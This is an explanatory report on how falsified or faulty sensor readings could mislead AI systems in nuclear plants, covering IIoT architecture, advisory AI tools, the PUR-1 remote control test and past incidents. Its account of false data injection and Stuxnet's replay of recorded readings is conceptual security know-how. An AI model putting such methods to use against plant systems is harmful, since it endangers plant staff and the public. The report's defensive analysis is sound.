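# Data integrity risks when industrial IoT sensor feeds drive AI decisions in nuclear facilities

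## How do sensor readings reach an AI system in a nuclear plant?

The Industrial Internet of Things (IIoT) consists of networked industrial sensors and devices that send data beyond the local control loop to other computers that collect and analyse it. In a nuclear power plant, such a sensor might measure the vibration of a pump, the temperature of a motor or the radiation level in a room. The software on those computers increasingly includes artificial intelligence (AI), often models trained on past readings to recognise when a machine is starting to fail. Lackner and Zarka (2026) write in *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies* that the nuclear industry is exploring this combination but adopts new technology more slowly than most industries.

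A sensor feed consists of the readings that reach a controller, a display or an AI model. The model has only this feed to work from, whereas a technician who doubts a reading can walk down to the pump and feel the casing.

### Heat, before and after shutdown

In a pressurised water reactor (PWR), the most common type of power reactor, the core heats water kept liquid by high pressure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the rest of the cycle in *Pressurized Water Reactors*. The hot water circulates through a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of water. The steam drives a turbine, a condenser turns the steam back into water, and pumps return it to the steam generator. One American layout in the NRC's *Reactor Concepts Manual* has two steam generators, four reactor coolant pumps and a pressuriser, the vessel that keeps the pressure steady.

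A scram, the rapid shutdown of a reactor, stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and producing heat. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts this heat at roughly 7% of the reactor's earlier power at the moment of shutdown, about 2% an hour later and 1% after a day. For a large plant that produces 3 gigawatts of heat, 1% is still 30 million watts (Touran, 2011). Cooling must continue for weeks, or the fuel overheats and may melt. The coolant pumps normally run on electricity from the grid. If the grid fails, other pumps supply emergency cooling water, and the NRC notes that on-site diesel generators can power them. A containment structure of concrete and steel, with walls three to five feet thick, surrounds the reactor and its steam generators.

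### What the readings tell an operator

Operators can't look into a running core, so they infer its state from instruments. Coolant flow is a direct check on heat removal. If flow drops while power stays the same, the fuel gets hotter. Containment pressure shows whether something has broken inside the building, because hot water escaping from a high-pressure pipe flashes into steam and raises the pressure.

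The meaning of a radiation reading depends on where the monitor is. Rising radiation in the steam line points to a leak between the two water circuits. In the containment air, it suggests leaking coolant or damaged fuel, and at a ventilation stack, it means that radioactive material is leaving the plant. Dudenhoeffer (2026), in *The Internet of Things and the Impact on Nuclear Facilities*, lists radiation monitoring and containment pressure among the typical safety-related systems of a pressurized water reactor.

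Vibration readings concern the plant's machines more than the reactor. An accelerometer on a pump or motor picks up small changes in movement. According to *Wireless Sensor Modalities at a Nuclear Plant Site to Collect Vibration Data* (Agarwal, 2020), these changes can reveal imbalance, looseness, misalignment or bearing wear before the damage is serious, which gives the plant more time to respond.

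Operators also check instruments against one another. A broken coolant pipe should raise containment pressure, lower primary loop pressure, and usually raise containment radiation. If only one gauge moves, an experienced operator starts to suspect that the gauge is faulty.

### Control, protection and monitoring

A plant's instrumentation and control (I&C) consists of its sensors, controllers, actuators and displays. Within I&C, the control system keeps the plant at its operating point during normal operation, for instance by opening a valve slightly when the water level in a steam generator falls. The protection system is separate safety equipment that scrams (rapidly shuts down) the reactor or starts emergency cooling when a measurement crosses a set limit. Monitoring systems only track and record plant conditions.

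The effect of a false reading depends on which system receives it. In the control system, it can move a valve without human approval. In the protection system, it can cause an unnecessary scram or prevent a necessary one. In a monitoring system, it has no effect until a person or a program acts on it.

So far, plant owners have mostly used IIoT sensors for monitoring. In *Industrial Internet of Things (IIoT) in nuclear*, a summary of an industry seminar, Laikari (2022) reports that the wireless network planned at Ringhals in Sweden was to carry only informative data and control no equipment. A speaker from the French operator EDF told the same seminar that monitoring-only systems were easier to connect, while links to control systems were still under discussion. For *Industrial Internet of Things in Nuclear*, Laikari and Backman (2021) surveyed experts from Nordic plants, who were keen to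 use more IIoT in non-safety-critical systems but not in safety-critical ones in the near future. Those views are five years old, but in January 2026 Dudenhoeffer similarly judged that regulatory scrutiny may limit near-term use to passive functions with no direct link to control.

Data used for "monitoring only" can still come from important equipment. IIoT sensors in US plants are used on machines including reactor coolant pumps and main feedwater valves, according to another speaker in Laikari's summary. At Arkansas Nuclear One, engineers put wireless vibration sensors on the four fans that circulate air inside the containment. Staff could previously collect these readings only once every 18 months. If one fan fails, the plant comes under a 72-hour operating limit, and repairs typically take five days. A wrong vibration reading cannot stop a fan, but it could lead staff to leave a failing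 one in service.

### One vibration reading, from pump to screen

Descriptions of the IIoT usually divide it into sensing, network, processing and application layers. A reading from a circulating water pump, a large pump that pushes river or sea water through the condenser, passes through all four. Idaho National Laboratory's *Integrated Risk-Informed Condition Based Maintenance Capability and Automated Platform* classes the circulating water system as non-safety-related, although it affects how much electricity the plant can generate. This makes the system a natural place to try new monitoring.

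In the sensing layer, an accelerometer turns the pump's movement into numbers. One commercial sensor in Agarwal's review contains three accelerometers and a thermocouple, runs on a battery, and attaches to the machine with epoxy or a stud. One version of this sensor takes up to 20,000 samples a second.

The network layer transmits the sensor readings. Agarwal compares three wireless routes: the company's Wi-Fi, a cellular gateway and a 900 MHz link. The 900 MHz link has limited ability to transmit a full waveform or spectrum, so the choice of route affects which data arrive. The data then go from the gateway to cloud storage, which may be private.

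Most of the interpretation happens in the processing layer. Raw acceleration data is hard to interpret by eye, so software applies a fast Fourier transform, which splits the signal into the frequencies it contains. If a pump turns 20 times a second, a strong peak at 20 Hz suggests a problem with the rotation, such as an imbalance. A failing roller bearing produces peaks at much higher frequencies, and Agarwal advises watching frequencies up to 70 times the speed of rotation, or 1,400 Hz for this pump. The software then reduces the waveform and the spectrum to indicators such as the peak value and the root mean square, a measure of overall strength. A single sensor can supply dozens of these indicators.

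AI models are normally part of the processing layer too. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool called VIPER that diagnoses the circulating water pumps at the Salem plant in New Jersey. Its inputs include the motor's vibration and current and several temperatures. A random forest (which combines many decision trees), a support vector model and a neural network each classify the pump's condition, and a majority vote decides the diagnosis. The majority was right in three of four test cases. In the fourth, debris had fouled the cooling water system, and only the neural network diagnosed it correctly. Following the model with the highest confidence would have given the right diagnosis in all four, but four cases are too few to establish which rule is better.

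Such models need examples of failure, but working plants supply few. Some of the faults at Salem happened only once between 2009 and 2020. The NRC documented an anomaly detector for recirculation pumps in a boiling water reactor, the other main type of water-cooled plant. Its data came from a simulator instead, which produced both the normal readings and the six kinds of malfunction.

The application layer presents the result to people. VIPER shows a maintenance engineer the diagnosis, the confidence of each model and the readings that most influenced the diagnosis. In the workflow Agarwal describes, staff who see an adverse trend update a database of component health, file a problem report and recommend a repair. This is advisory AI, meaning the system informs or recommends while a person decides. The diagnostic label and confidence percentage the engineer sees are derived from a handful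 of indicators, which are derived from a few thousand acceleration values that the engineer will probably never see.

The same feed can also supply more than one program. Idaho National Laboratory has used wireless vibration readings from a circulating water pump motor to develop a digital twin, a computer model updated with live readings. An error at the sensor would reach every model that uses its readings.

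### Edge and cloud

Edge computing analyses sensor data near their source, on the sensor's gateway or another local device. It shortens delays, cuts the volume of data to send, and can keep sensitive data on site. Cloud computing sends data to remote data centres, which offer more computing power and long-term storage but respond more slowly. Many systems mix the two, partly because of the volume of data. Dudenhoeffer cites an energy utility that recorded more than 1.8 billion sensor values a day from a single fleet of equipment.

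A company can also run its own central servers. Laikari and Backman found that nuclear plants want to keep confidential and safety-critical data on machines they own, and Nordic plants face restrictions on using servers abroad.

Condensing data at the edge makes readings harder to verify later. If the edge device sent on a peak value and discarded the waveform, for example, nobody can check whether the peak was real.

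### Levels, islands and trust

The four layers describe the path the data takes. Engineers use the Purdue model, which has six levels, to describe where equipment sits in the plant's networks. The table follows Dudenhoeffer's version for a nuclear plant, with a pump added as an example.

| Level | What sits there | Example for a pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Vibration sensor, motor switch |
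| 1: Local control | Controllers for a single process | Controller that starts and stops the pump |
| 2: Area supervision | Dedicated control of one production system | Operator's station for the cooling water system |
| 3: Plant supervision | Monitoring and operational control across the plant | Overview display of all plant systems |
| 4: Site planning and logistics | Support work on the site, linked to the company network | Maintenance schedule |
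| 5: Enterprise | Business services at headquarters or in the cloud | Comparison of pumps across several plants |

The model greatly simplifies a real plant, which has hundreds of systems, some more closely linked than others. Its most important feature is the boundary between levels 3 and 4, which separates the systems that run the plant, below, from ordinary business computing, above. Nuclear designers have kept the two strictly apart, an approach the industry calls the "island" concept. Staff run the plant from the site, with little or no outside connection, and current reactor designs do not allow for remote operation of safety or control systems.

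Devices on the isolated network, including controllers, accept any message sent over it as genuine, without authentication (proof of who sent it) or encryption. Dudenhoeffer explains that engineers built these networks for performance, often with little thought for cyber security, and that leaving out these protections keeps the networks simple and fast. This design is reasonable as long as no outsider can reach the network.

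IIoT works against this separation because its benefit comes from moving data to places where other computers can combine them. A wireless sensor of the kind described above sits at level 0 and can send its readings over company Wi-Fi to a cloud service at level 5, bypassing every level in between. Outward traffic is easier to secure than return traffic. US plants already transmit selected measurements to the regulator through its Emergency Response Data System, and a data diode, hardware that lets data flow in one direction only, can keep such a channel from becoming a way in. But Dudenhoeffer's account of the application layer allows for information and actions to flow back to the plant's control and decision processes, which would give outside systems a path into the otherwise isolated network.

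Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, studied whether nuclear control systems could adopt "zero trust", an approach that requires every user and device to prove its identity before getting access. Dudenhoeffer reports that Sandia judged three of the approach's seven basic principles essentially impossible to apply in current plants, because the extra checks could add delay and new ways to fail.

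Part of the difficulty is that even a new plant's design can predate the IIoT. Engineers began work on the APR1400, a South Korean reactor, in 1992, and its newest unit, in the United Arab Emirates, entered commercial operation in September 2024. New plants still contain far more digital equipment than their predecessors. Dudenhoeffer gives hundreds of digital devices for an older plant and thousands for a modern one. Owners of old plants may have little choice about adding networked equipment. Lackner and Zarka warn that replacement parts often come with built-in networking, which the manufacturer may not clearly identify and staff cannot always switch off.

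### What data integrity means

Data integrity means that readings are accurate, complete and unaltered from the instrument to the point of use. Security specialists distinguish it from confidentiality, which means that only the right people can see the data, and from availability, which means that the data are there when needed. Laikari and Backman list four general kinds of attack. Interruption takes data away and harms availability. Interception lets an outsider read data and harms confidentiality. Modification changes real data and fabrication invents false data, and both harm integrity.

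In a sensor feed, a loss of integrity is the hardest of these to notice, because a wrong reading can look exactly like a right one. A missing reading leaves a gap on the display, and operators have procedures for lost instruments. A stolen vibration log may embarrass the company or help an intruder plan, but the pump runs as before.

In a case from Laikari's seminar summary, the temperature of a condensate pump motor at a nuclear plant rose from 106°C to 114°C, still below the level that would set off a control room alarm. Analytics software flagged the rise, and engineers traced it to a malfunctioning cooling fan. The motor really was hotter, but a drifting temperature sensor, or someone altering the readings on their way to the software, could have produced the same line on the chart.

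Accidental sensor faults have physical causes. Instruments drift with age or stick at one value, batteries run down, and radio noise from electric motors disturbs wireless links. These faults often affect one instrument at a time, regardless of what the plant is doing, and a second instrument measuring the same thing will often expose them. False data injection is the deliberate replacement or alteration of readings so that the recipient sees values the plant did not produce. An attacker chooses the value and the moment, and may also alter several readings together so that they agree, which defeats the comparison an operator would normally make.

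The models at Salem were trained on data labeled as healthy, fouled, or showing one particular pump fault. No label covers false readings, so the models would still assign a falsified feed one of these three labels. VIPER also checks for inputs unlike its training data, but in tests by Walker and colleagues, that check marked all four cases as outliers, including the healthy pump.

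## What is AI allowed to decide in nuclear plants today?

At commercial nuclear plants in late 2026, AI advises the people who make the decisions. The most widely adopted assistants work from documents, while AI that reads live sensors mostly reports on the condition of machines. Closed-loop AI, whose output changes the plant without a person approving each action, has advanced no further than a test on PUR-1, a very small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana.

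Hardware is one reason AI's role is limited. According to Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026), digital technology at other US reactors is mostly limited to sensors and has not reached the controls. Where operators still turn knobs by hand, an AI model can recommend an adjustment but cannot make it.

| System | What it reads | What it may do | Status in late 2026 |
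|---|---|---|---|
| NIVA, a shared assistant for US plants | Industry documents | Answer questions | Available to the whole fleet |
| NIVA's troubleshooting tool | Industry documents | Help plan work on degraded equipment | In development at the August launch |
| Predictive maintenance | Live sensors | Warn of wear and suggest a cause | Running at some plants |
| PUR-1 remote control | Live sensors | Move an auxiliary rod | Tested on a research reactor |

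### Assistants that read documents

In August 2026, Atomic Canyon opened its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) to all US commercial plants. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes two tools at launch. The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The Operating Experience Assistant finds records of past experience relevant to a user's problem. Atomic Canyon trained the search models behind both tools on more than 53 million pages of NRC data.

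Plants tried the assistants for six months before the launch. Early users included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors at 12 plants. Atomic Canyon presents the launch as a move from pilot testing into everyday operational use, but it announced only that staff at any plant can now use NIVA, not how many use it. In Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), the company's founder, Trey Lauderdale, said the purpose was to help workers do more and never to replace them.

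Nuclear Engineering International reports that NIVA's answers include citations that staff can check. A falsified pump reading cannot directly change a regulatory guide, so the main risk from the two tools now in service is that someone acts on a wrong answer without checking it.

The troubleshooting tool is more closely tied to sensor data, because staff often learn from sensors that a component is degraded. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) says the tool is meant to help write plans for degraded components or system conditions. Austin, who works at the Electric Power Research Institute, scheduled this module for the second quarter of 2026, but it was still in development at the August launch, with a pilot due later in the year. If a false vibration reading points to a worn bearing, such a tool could retrieve accurate documents about bearings, cite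 them correctly, and help write a careful plan for the wrong repair.

Atomic Canyon also sells Neutron, which applies the same kind of AI to a single station's procedures, engineering records and maintenance history. The company announced its first installation, at Diablo Canyon in California, in November 2024. A maintenance history contains conclusions that staff drew from sensor readings, so an error caused by an old false reading could remain in the records.

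Reactor designers are adopting similar tools. NuScale Power, which designs small modular reactors, announced in August that it was deploying an assistant to cut the time staff spend searching for information by up to 80% (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026).

### Advice from live sensors

The predictive maintenance tools described in the previous section already apply AI to live readings, but an engineer decides whether to make a repair. Dudenhoeffer writes that nuclear facilities also commonly use IIoT to send data on network traffic and computer activity to a security centre, which looks for signs of an intrusion.

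Permission can also depend on the state of the plant. Dudenhoeffer points out that a plant may prohibit remote connections while the reactor is at power but permit them for maintenance during a shutdown. One example is a robotic dog that surveys radiation levels or looks for steam leaks. Such robots have already done this work at nuclear sites.

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between digital shadows and digital twins. A digital shadow receives data automatically from the plant and sends nothing back, so a false reading in it can mislead only the people who consult it. The paper describes shadows as typical of nuclear facilities isolated from outside networks. A digital twin, in the paper's stricter sense of the term, can also send information or commands back to the equipment.

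Their own digital twin includes a language-model assistant that answers questions using operator logs, technical specifications, procedures and live data streams. The assistant displays the passages it retrieved so that an operator can check the documents, but the operator would need another instrument to check the live values.

### The PUR-1 test

In July 2026, researchers announced that they had adjusted the power of Purdue's PUR-1 research reactor remotely and automatically, in real time. The main account is Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). Patel's *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (September 2026) described the test as a first for the United States.

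The experiment linked the reactor in Indiana, high-performance computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. The aim was only to smooth out small fluctuations and hold the power steady, and nobody at the reactor moved a control rod by hand. The team began with a conventional automatic control loop, which did not use AI, and then added a reinforcement learning model, a type of AI that learns by trial and error which actions work best.

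Theos and colleagues, the Purdue group that built the twin, report that a digital controller monitors more than 2,000 parameters and that the readings leave the reactor's network through a one-way data diode. Commands go to a separate test rig in the reactor pool, where a motorised arm moves an auxiliary rod made of indium foils in a sealed plastic container. The rod displaces some of the surrounding water, which slightly changes the number of neutrons in the core and therefore the power. The reactor's three control rods belong to a different system, which the twin cannot command.

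This layout limits what a false reading can do. If someone altered the feed after it left the reactor's controller, the AI might move the auxiliary rod the wrong way, but the reactor's safety system would still have the original readings and could act on them. A false signal from a neutron detector would be worse because it could reach both the AI and the safety system.

The software has limits of its own. One of Purdue's controllers plans each rod movement within set bounds on reactor power, on the rate at which power changes and on reactivity, a measure of how strongly the chain reaction tends to grow or shrink. Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, has presented a related design that evaluates actions before taking them:

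1. Fixed rules restrict which actions the software may consider.
2. An AI model forecasts how the reactor would respond to each.
3. A scoring system rates the forecasts and rules out any action that would exceed a safety constraint.
4. The software chooses the action with the highest score.

However, the forecasts depend on sensor readings. If the feed understates the reactor's power, an action that would exceed the limit can pass. In its announcement, Idaho National Laboratory did not specify which software limits applied in the three-site test or who was supervising at the reactor, but it did state that the reactor's own safety controls had final authority throughout.

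Purdue's engineers also found false readings that no attacker had caused. An ultrasonic sensor tracks the position of the auxiliary rod, and reflections from nearby objects occasionally produced extreme outliers. The engineers repositioned the sensor and smoothed its output with a moving average. They also prepared for missing data. When messages from the reactor fail to arrive, the controller can act on an estimate from the twin until the measurements return.

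Security measures take up time in such a loop, and the twin has to keep pace with a reactor system that updates once a second. In separate tests at PUR-1, sending encrypted readings took about 0.39 seconds on average, leaving about 0.61 seconds for everything else. The main calculations fit into that time, but a detailed three-dimensional display sometimes did not.

The test shows that remote AI control can work on a real reactor, but it is weak evidence about safety at a power plant. PUR-1 produces enough power to run about ten microwave ovens. The 3-gigawatt plant in the previous section produces roughly 300,000 times as much heat and needs cooling for weeks after a shutdown. PUR-1 is cooled by the natural circulation of water in its pool and has no coolant pumps that a false reading could stop.

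### Plans for automated control

More ambitious projects are at an earlier stage. Larson (2026), in *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, reports a partnership between Microsoft and the US Department of Energy to automate reactor control and reduce licensing paperwork at national laboratories. Unlike an error in a licensing draft, which a reviewer can catch before the draft is used, an error in a control system can change the reactor before anyone checks it.

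The Genesis Mission is the department's national programme for using AI to speed up work including reactor design, licensing and operation. Idaho National Laboratory presents the PUR-1 test as a contribution to the mission, but funded it through a separate research programme. The laboratory also describes the mission's approach as "human-in-the-loop", meaning that people remain part of the process. Their role could be anything from approving each command to watching a screen, so it is unclear from the phrase how much authority the AI will have.

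Idaho National Laboratory has also announced Prometheus, a project with the chip company Nvidia to use AI in designing, licensing and operating reactors. According to the American Nuclear Society's *INL teams with Nvidia in Prometheus project to accelerate nuclear deployment*, a small reactor called MARVEL will supply real data for checking digital twins. MARVEL should be operating by late 2027, so any results are at least a year away.

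### Are the extra sensors worth the risk?

The first argument for connecting more of a plant is that it could save money. According to Dudenhoeffer, operation and maintenance account for 40 to 70% of the cost of generating nuclear power, and a day without electricity production costs $1 million to $2 million. The percentage comes from a 2007 conference paper, so it may not describe plants today. The savings from better maintenance would also be smaller than that percentage, since sensors would remove only part of the cost.

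A containment fan at Arkansas Nuclear One typically takes about two days longer to repair than the plant's operating limit allows. An unexpected failure could therefore keep the plant shut for about two days and cost $2 million to $4 million, not counting the time needed to restart. A vibration sensor that gives enough warning to plan the repair could pay for itself by preventing one such shutdown. The age of reactors strengthens the case for these sensors, since Dudenhoeffer gives the worldwide average as 32 years, and many owners hope to run theirs for 60 to 80.

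For small reactors in remote places, the argument is about staffing costs. A microreactor sells far less electricity than a large plant, so a full crew at every site would cost more per unit of electricity sold. Chatzidakis told Purdue University that one control room, hundreds or thousands of miles away, could monitor several reactors at once. How much this would save is still unknown, and one proposed use of PUR-1 is to measure it.

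In *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI*, El-Khatib and Madani (2026) argue that networked sensors have made factories and logistics more efficient, but that the benefit is less clear in nuclear plants, which already have highly reliable monitoring and control systems with strict redundancy. More sensors may therefore bring only marginal gains, along with regulatory work, years of revalidation and potentially significant cyber risks. The paper leaves open whether the gains justify the risks.

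They are concerned partly because a networked sensor needs far more upkeep than a conventional gauge. It requires regular software updates and remote management, often from several suppliers with different security standards. Nuclear plants validate changes before installing them, which protects against faulty updates but can leave a known weakness unpatched for longer. One supplier may release a fix quickly while another waits for certification, so part of the system stays exposed.

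False readings can also cause the losses that the sensors are supposed to prevent. El-Khatib and Madani describe an attacker who falsifies turbine vibration readings to force an unnecessary scram. At Dudenhoeffer's rate, the resulting shutdown would cost the owner $1 million to $2 million a day.

Their argument is most convincing where a new sensor would duplicate good instruments, and weaker where the plant would otherwise have little information, as with the containment fans at Arkansas Nuclear One. Dudenhoeffer is more optimistic about IIoT but also advises plants to collect data for a purpose, not just because they can. He lists an unclear business case among the technology's challenges.

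The two sides are also partly discussing different reactors. El-Khatib and Madani compare IIoT with the systems that existing plants have. Lackner and Zarka agree that IIoT is likely to be difficult to install securely in existing reactors, but expect that designers of new reactors can build it in securely.

At an existing plant, a one-way feed of vibration data to a maintenance engineer can deliver much of the saving without giving any outside system a path back to the equipment. A remotely operated microreactor has to accept commands from outside, and its operators would depend on the sensor feed to learn what those commands had done.

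## What have past incidents shown about wrong readings?

Wrong readings have misled nuclear operators since long before plants had networked sensors. In the four incidents below, two readings were wrong by accident, one was deliberately falsified, and the cause of the fourth is still in dispute. In each case, people or conventional automatic equipment acted on the readings, not AI. The incidents are therefore evidence of how readings fail and how people respond, but not of how an AI model would have performed.

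### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 am on 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a pressurised water reactor in Pennsylvania, lost the main water supply to its steam generators. Less heat was leaving the reactor's coolant, so the pressure rose. Within seconds a relief valve on the pressuriser opened to let out steam, and the reactor shut down automatically. The pressure then dropped, and the control system signalled the valve to close.

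A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean the valve had shut. Meanwhile, the water level in the pressuriser was rising, which suggested the reactor had plenty of coolant.

In fact the valve had stuck open, and coolant was escaping through it. The light showed only whether the solenoid, the electromagnet that operates the valve, had power, so it would have gone out at the command to close whether or not the valve moved.

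The level gauge was working correctly but still misled the operators. In normal operation, the pressuriser is the only part of the coolant circuit that contains a pocket of steam. If it is partly full, everything below it must be completely full, so operators can use its level to judge whether the whole circuit has enough coolant. Once the pressure had fallen far enough, water began to boil elsewhere in the circuit. The steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose even as the total amount of coolant fell. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor vessel.

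The protection system had responded correctly to the low pressure by automatically starting emergency pumps, which were replacing the lost water. But the operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely. Because a gauge indicated that it was filling, they overrode the system within about five minutes, shutting down one pump and cutting the flow from another.

The leak lasted more than two hours, until staff closed a second valve in the same line at 6:22 am. By then the top of the core had been out of the water long enough to overheat, and about half of the core eventually melted. The containment held, and little radioactive material escaped.

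Besides trusting misleading readings, staff dismissed correct ones from other instruments the same day. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, a sign that steam was passing through, but operators were used to high temperatures there because the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks. Later that morning, some temperature probes in the core read above 2,000°F (about 1,100°C), but others read much lower, and managers decided that the probes were unreliable. In the afternoon, hydrogen burned inside the containment and caused a jump in pressure, which some staff put down to an electrical fault.

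Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The pressuriser level rose in the same way, and operators there also cut back the emergency water. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the core was unharmed. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that engineers had recognised the danger at Davis-Besse, but that no clear warning had reached operators at other plants. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required plants to install a direct indication of whether such valves are open.

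### Fukushima Daiichi unit 1, 2011

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan was a boiling water reactor, in which water boils inside the reactor vessel. After an emergency shutdown, the most important reading is the height of the water above the fuel. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the backup generators and batteries. Most of the control room's instruments stopped working.

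Workers brought in batteries to power a few of the instruments. At 21:19 the water-level gauge for unit 1 started working again and read 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel. By 22:00 it read 55 centimetres.

The fuel was probably already melting. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later calculated that the water had dropped below the top of the fuel at around 18:00, about three hours after the earthquake, and that damage began within the next hour.

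The error came from how the gauge inferred the water level in the reactor vessel. It compared the pressure from that water with the pressure from a reference column, a pipe outside the vessel that normally stays full. A smaller difference gives a higher reading. As the accident heated the containment, water in the reference column boiled away, so the difference shrank and the gauge read too high.

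Managers in the site's emergency centre believed that the unit's isolation condenser, a backup cooling system that needs no pumps, was still running. The gauge seemed to confirm this, and they were at first more worried about unit 2, for which they had no level reading. Over the next few hours, evidence grew that the gauge was wrong. Shortly before 22:00, managers barred staff from the reactor building because radiation there had risen so much. Just before midnight, workers managed to read the containment pressure and found it far above normal. The site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, then ordered preparations to vent the containment.

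Fire engines began pumping water into the reactor before dawn, and that afternoon hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded and blew the top off the building. The false level reading delayed the managers in recognising which reactor was in the worst state, but it did not cause the meltdown, since the core was already in trouble when the gauge came back on.

For weeks after that night, the gauges wrongly showed water about 1.7 metres below the top of the fuel, which would have left more than half the fuel covered. In May, workers recalibrated one gauge and found that the water was more than five metres below the top of the fuel, lower than the bottom of an intact core. TEPCO then announced that most of the fuel had melted and fallen.

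Unit 1 had two such gauges, and they gave similar readings throughout those weeks. This was a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent channels fail at once. The same heat had affected both reference columns, so comparing the gauges with each other could not reveal the error, although comparing them with radiation and containment pressure could.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

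Stuxnet was malware that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. A security company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, after it had been active for months or longer.

Stuxnet recorded readings during normal operation and played them back while it drove the centrifuges outside their safe limits, so the operators' displays showed a plant running normally. This is a replay attack, a form of false data injection that uses genuine readings from an earlier time. Because the readings came from normal operation, the attack is hard to spot by inspecting them, and it can defeat a detector that checks only whether readings look normal.

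The malware placed itself between the equipment and the controller's ordinary program, so it could feed recorded values to that program as well as to the operators' screens. Even well-designed automatic alarms and shutdown functions that depended on those values would not have detected a fault, and a vigilant operator would have seen only normal readings.

Iran eventually replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, according to outside analysts using inspection records from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In November 2010, Iran's president acknowledged that malicious software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

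Stuxnet's method is well documented, but the evidence of the damage it caused is weaker. Several security companies analyzed the code and published what it did. Iran has not published a technical investigation, and the targeted centrifuge model often failed for other reasons, so nobody outside the country can say exactly how many centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed.

Natanz had no reactor, and a broken centrifuge, unlike a reactor after shutdown, does not need weeks of cooling. Most analysts think the attackers knew the equipment in detail and had the resources of at least one state. The case shows that attackers can falsify a nuclear facility's readings convincingly enough to fool both staff and automation, but not that a less capable attacker could do the same, or that anyone could do it to a reactor's protection system.

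### The Chernobyl radiation readings, 2022

On 24 February 2022, Russian troops took over the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Ukraine and the contaminated exclusion zone around it. That day and the next, readings from radiation detectors across the zone rose suddenly.

The battery-powered detectors send their readings by radio to a base station in the town of Chernobyl, where software processes them and passes them to the Ukrainian regulator, the IAEA and a public map. In *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil* (2023), Wood, Beresford and colleagues counted spikes at 39 of the 66 working detectors. The largest relative increase was at Ladyzhychi, about 30 kilometres from the plant, where the reading rose to 576 times its usual level. In Reversemode's *What Really Happened in Chernobyl During the Beginning of the Russian Invasion?* (2024), the security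 researcher Ruben Santamarta counted 42 stations and 63 spikes. The highest reading was 93 microsieverts per hour. A month after the Fukushima Daiichi accident, the highest level within 80 kilometres of that plant, excluding the plant itself, was 91.

What happened on the ground is disputed, but the radiation almost certainly did not rise as the map showed. Between 28 February and 2 March, 55 of the detectors came back online, and all gave normal readings. Radioactive material heavy enough to cause such spikes would have left contamination behind. A survey led by Ukraine's nuclear regulator later that year found none, according to Reversemode's *Ukraine's nuclear regulator confirms Chernobyl's post-invasion radiation spikes had an 'abnormal origin'* (2024).

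Officials had to respond long before any survey was possible. On 25 February, IAEA's *Update 1* (2022) reported the regulator's suggestion that military vehicles had stirred up contaminated soil at Chernobyl. The agency judged that readings of up to 9.46 microsieverts per hour were low and posed no danger to the public. But two detectors had already reached 93 microsieverts per hour that morning, and the figures were on a public website. Zero Day's *Radiation Spikes at Chernobyl* (2023), by the journalist Kim Zetter, quotes a Finnish radiation inspector as saying that levels above 100 microsieverts per hour for more than 48 hours would normally lead to an evacuation.

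The IAEA's summary report, *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022), records that the agency's automatic feed from the site had stopped on 24 February. The agency was relying on numbers from the regulator. Its reassurance turned out to be right, but the figures it gave could not have justified that reassurance if the higher readings had been real.

#### Disturbed dust

The dust explanation was a reasonable first guess because the soil is radioactive and hundreds of heavy vehicles were driving through the zone. In the BBC's *Chernobyl*, Professor Corkhill, an outside expert, said the traffic would have kicked up dust and that levels should fall over the next couple of days.

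Wood and colleagues modelled the dust explanation under conditions that heavily favoured it. They assumed that the top three centimetres of soil within 50 metres of a detector all rose into the air and stayed there for an hour, and they ignored the radiation that the airborne soil itself would block. Even then, the reading would have only roughly doubled, or tripled if the detector stood on a concrete base. When they included the blocking effect, the reading did not increase at all. Dust might account for a few of the smallest spikes, but it can't explain a 576-fold increase.

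The timing also doesn't fit dust as the cause. Nine detectors returned to normal within three hours of their spikes and then went offline, while the other 30 went offline straight away. Reversemode adds that the same network recorded no spikes during the severe forest fires of 2020, which lifted far more radioactive material into the air.

Wood and colleagues assumed fairly dry soil because no rain or snow had fallen since 20 February, but Reversemode points to video of damp roads with snow beside them. The disagreement matters little because Wood and colleagues modelled all of the topsoil as being lifted, however damp it was.

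The official explanation nevertheless lasted for months. The IAEA repeated it in its April summary. During a visit on 26 April, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, attributed the increases to heavy equipment, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Radiation level at Chornobyl NPP normal*. Reversemode reports that the Ukrainian survey team later called the dust explanation "barely plausible".

#### A leak from the plant

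Wood and colleagues did not find the pattern expected from a leak, which would have raised readings near its source first and then spread with the wind. The first detector to spike was about 17 kilometres east of the plant, most of the largest relative increases were far to the west, and winds were light. The return to normal levels is also evidence against a leak.

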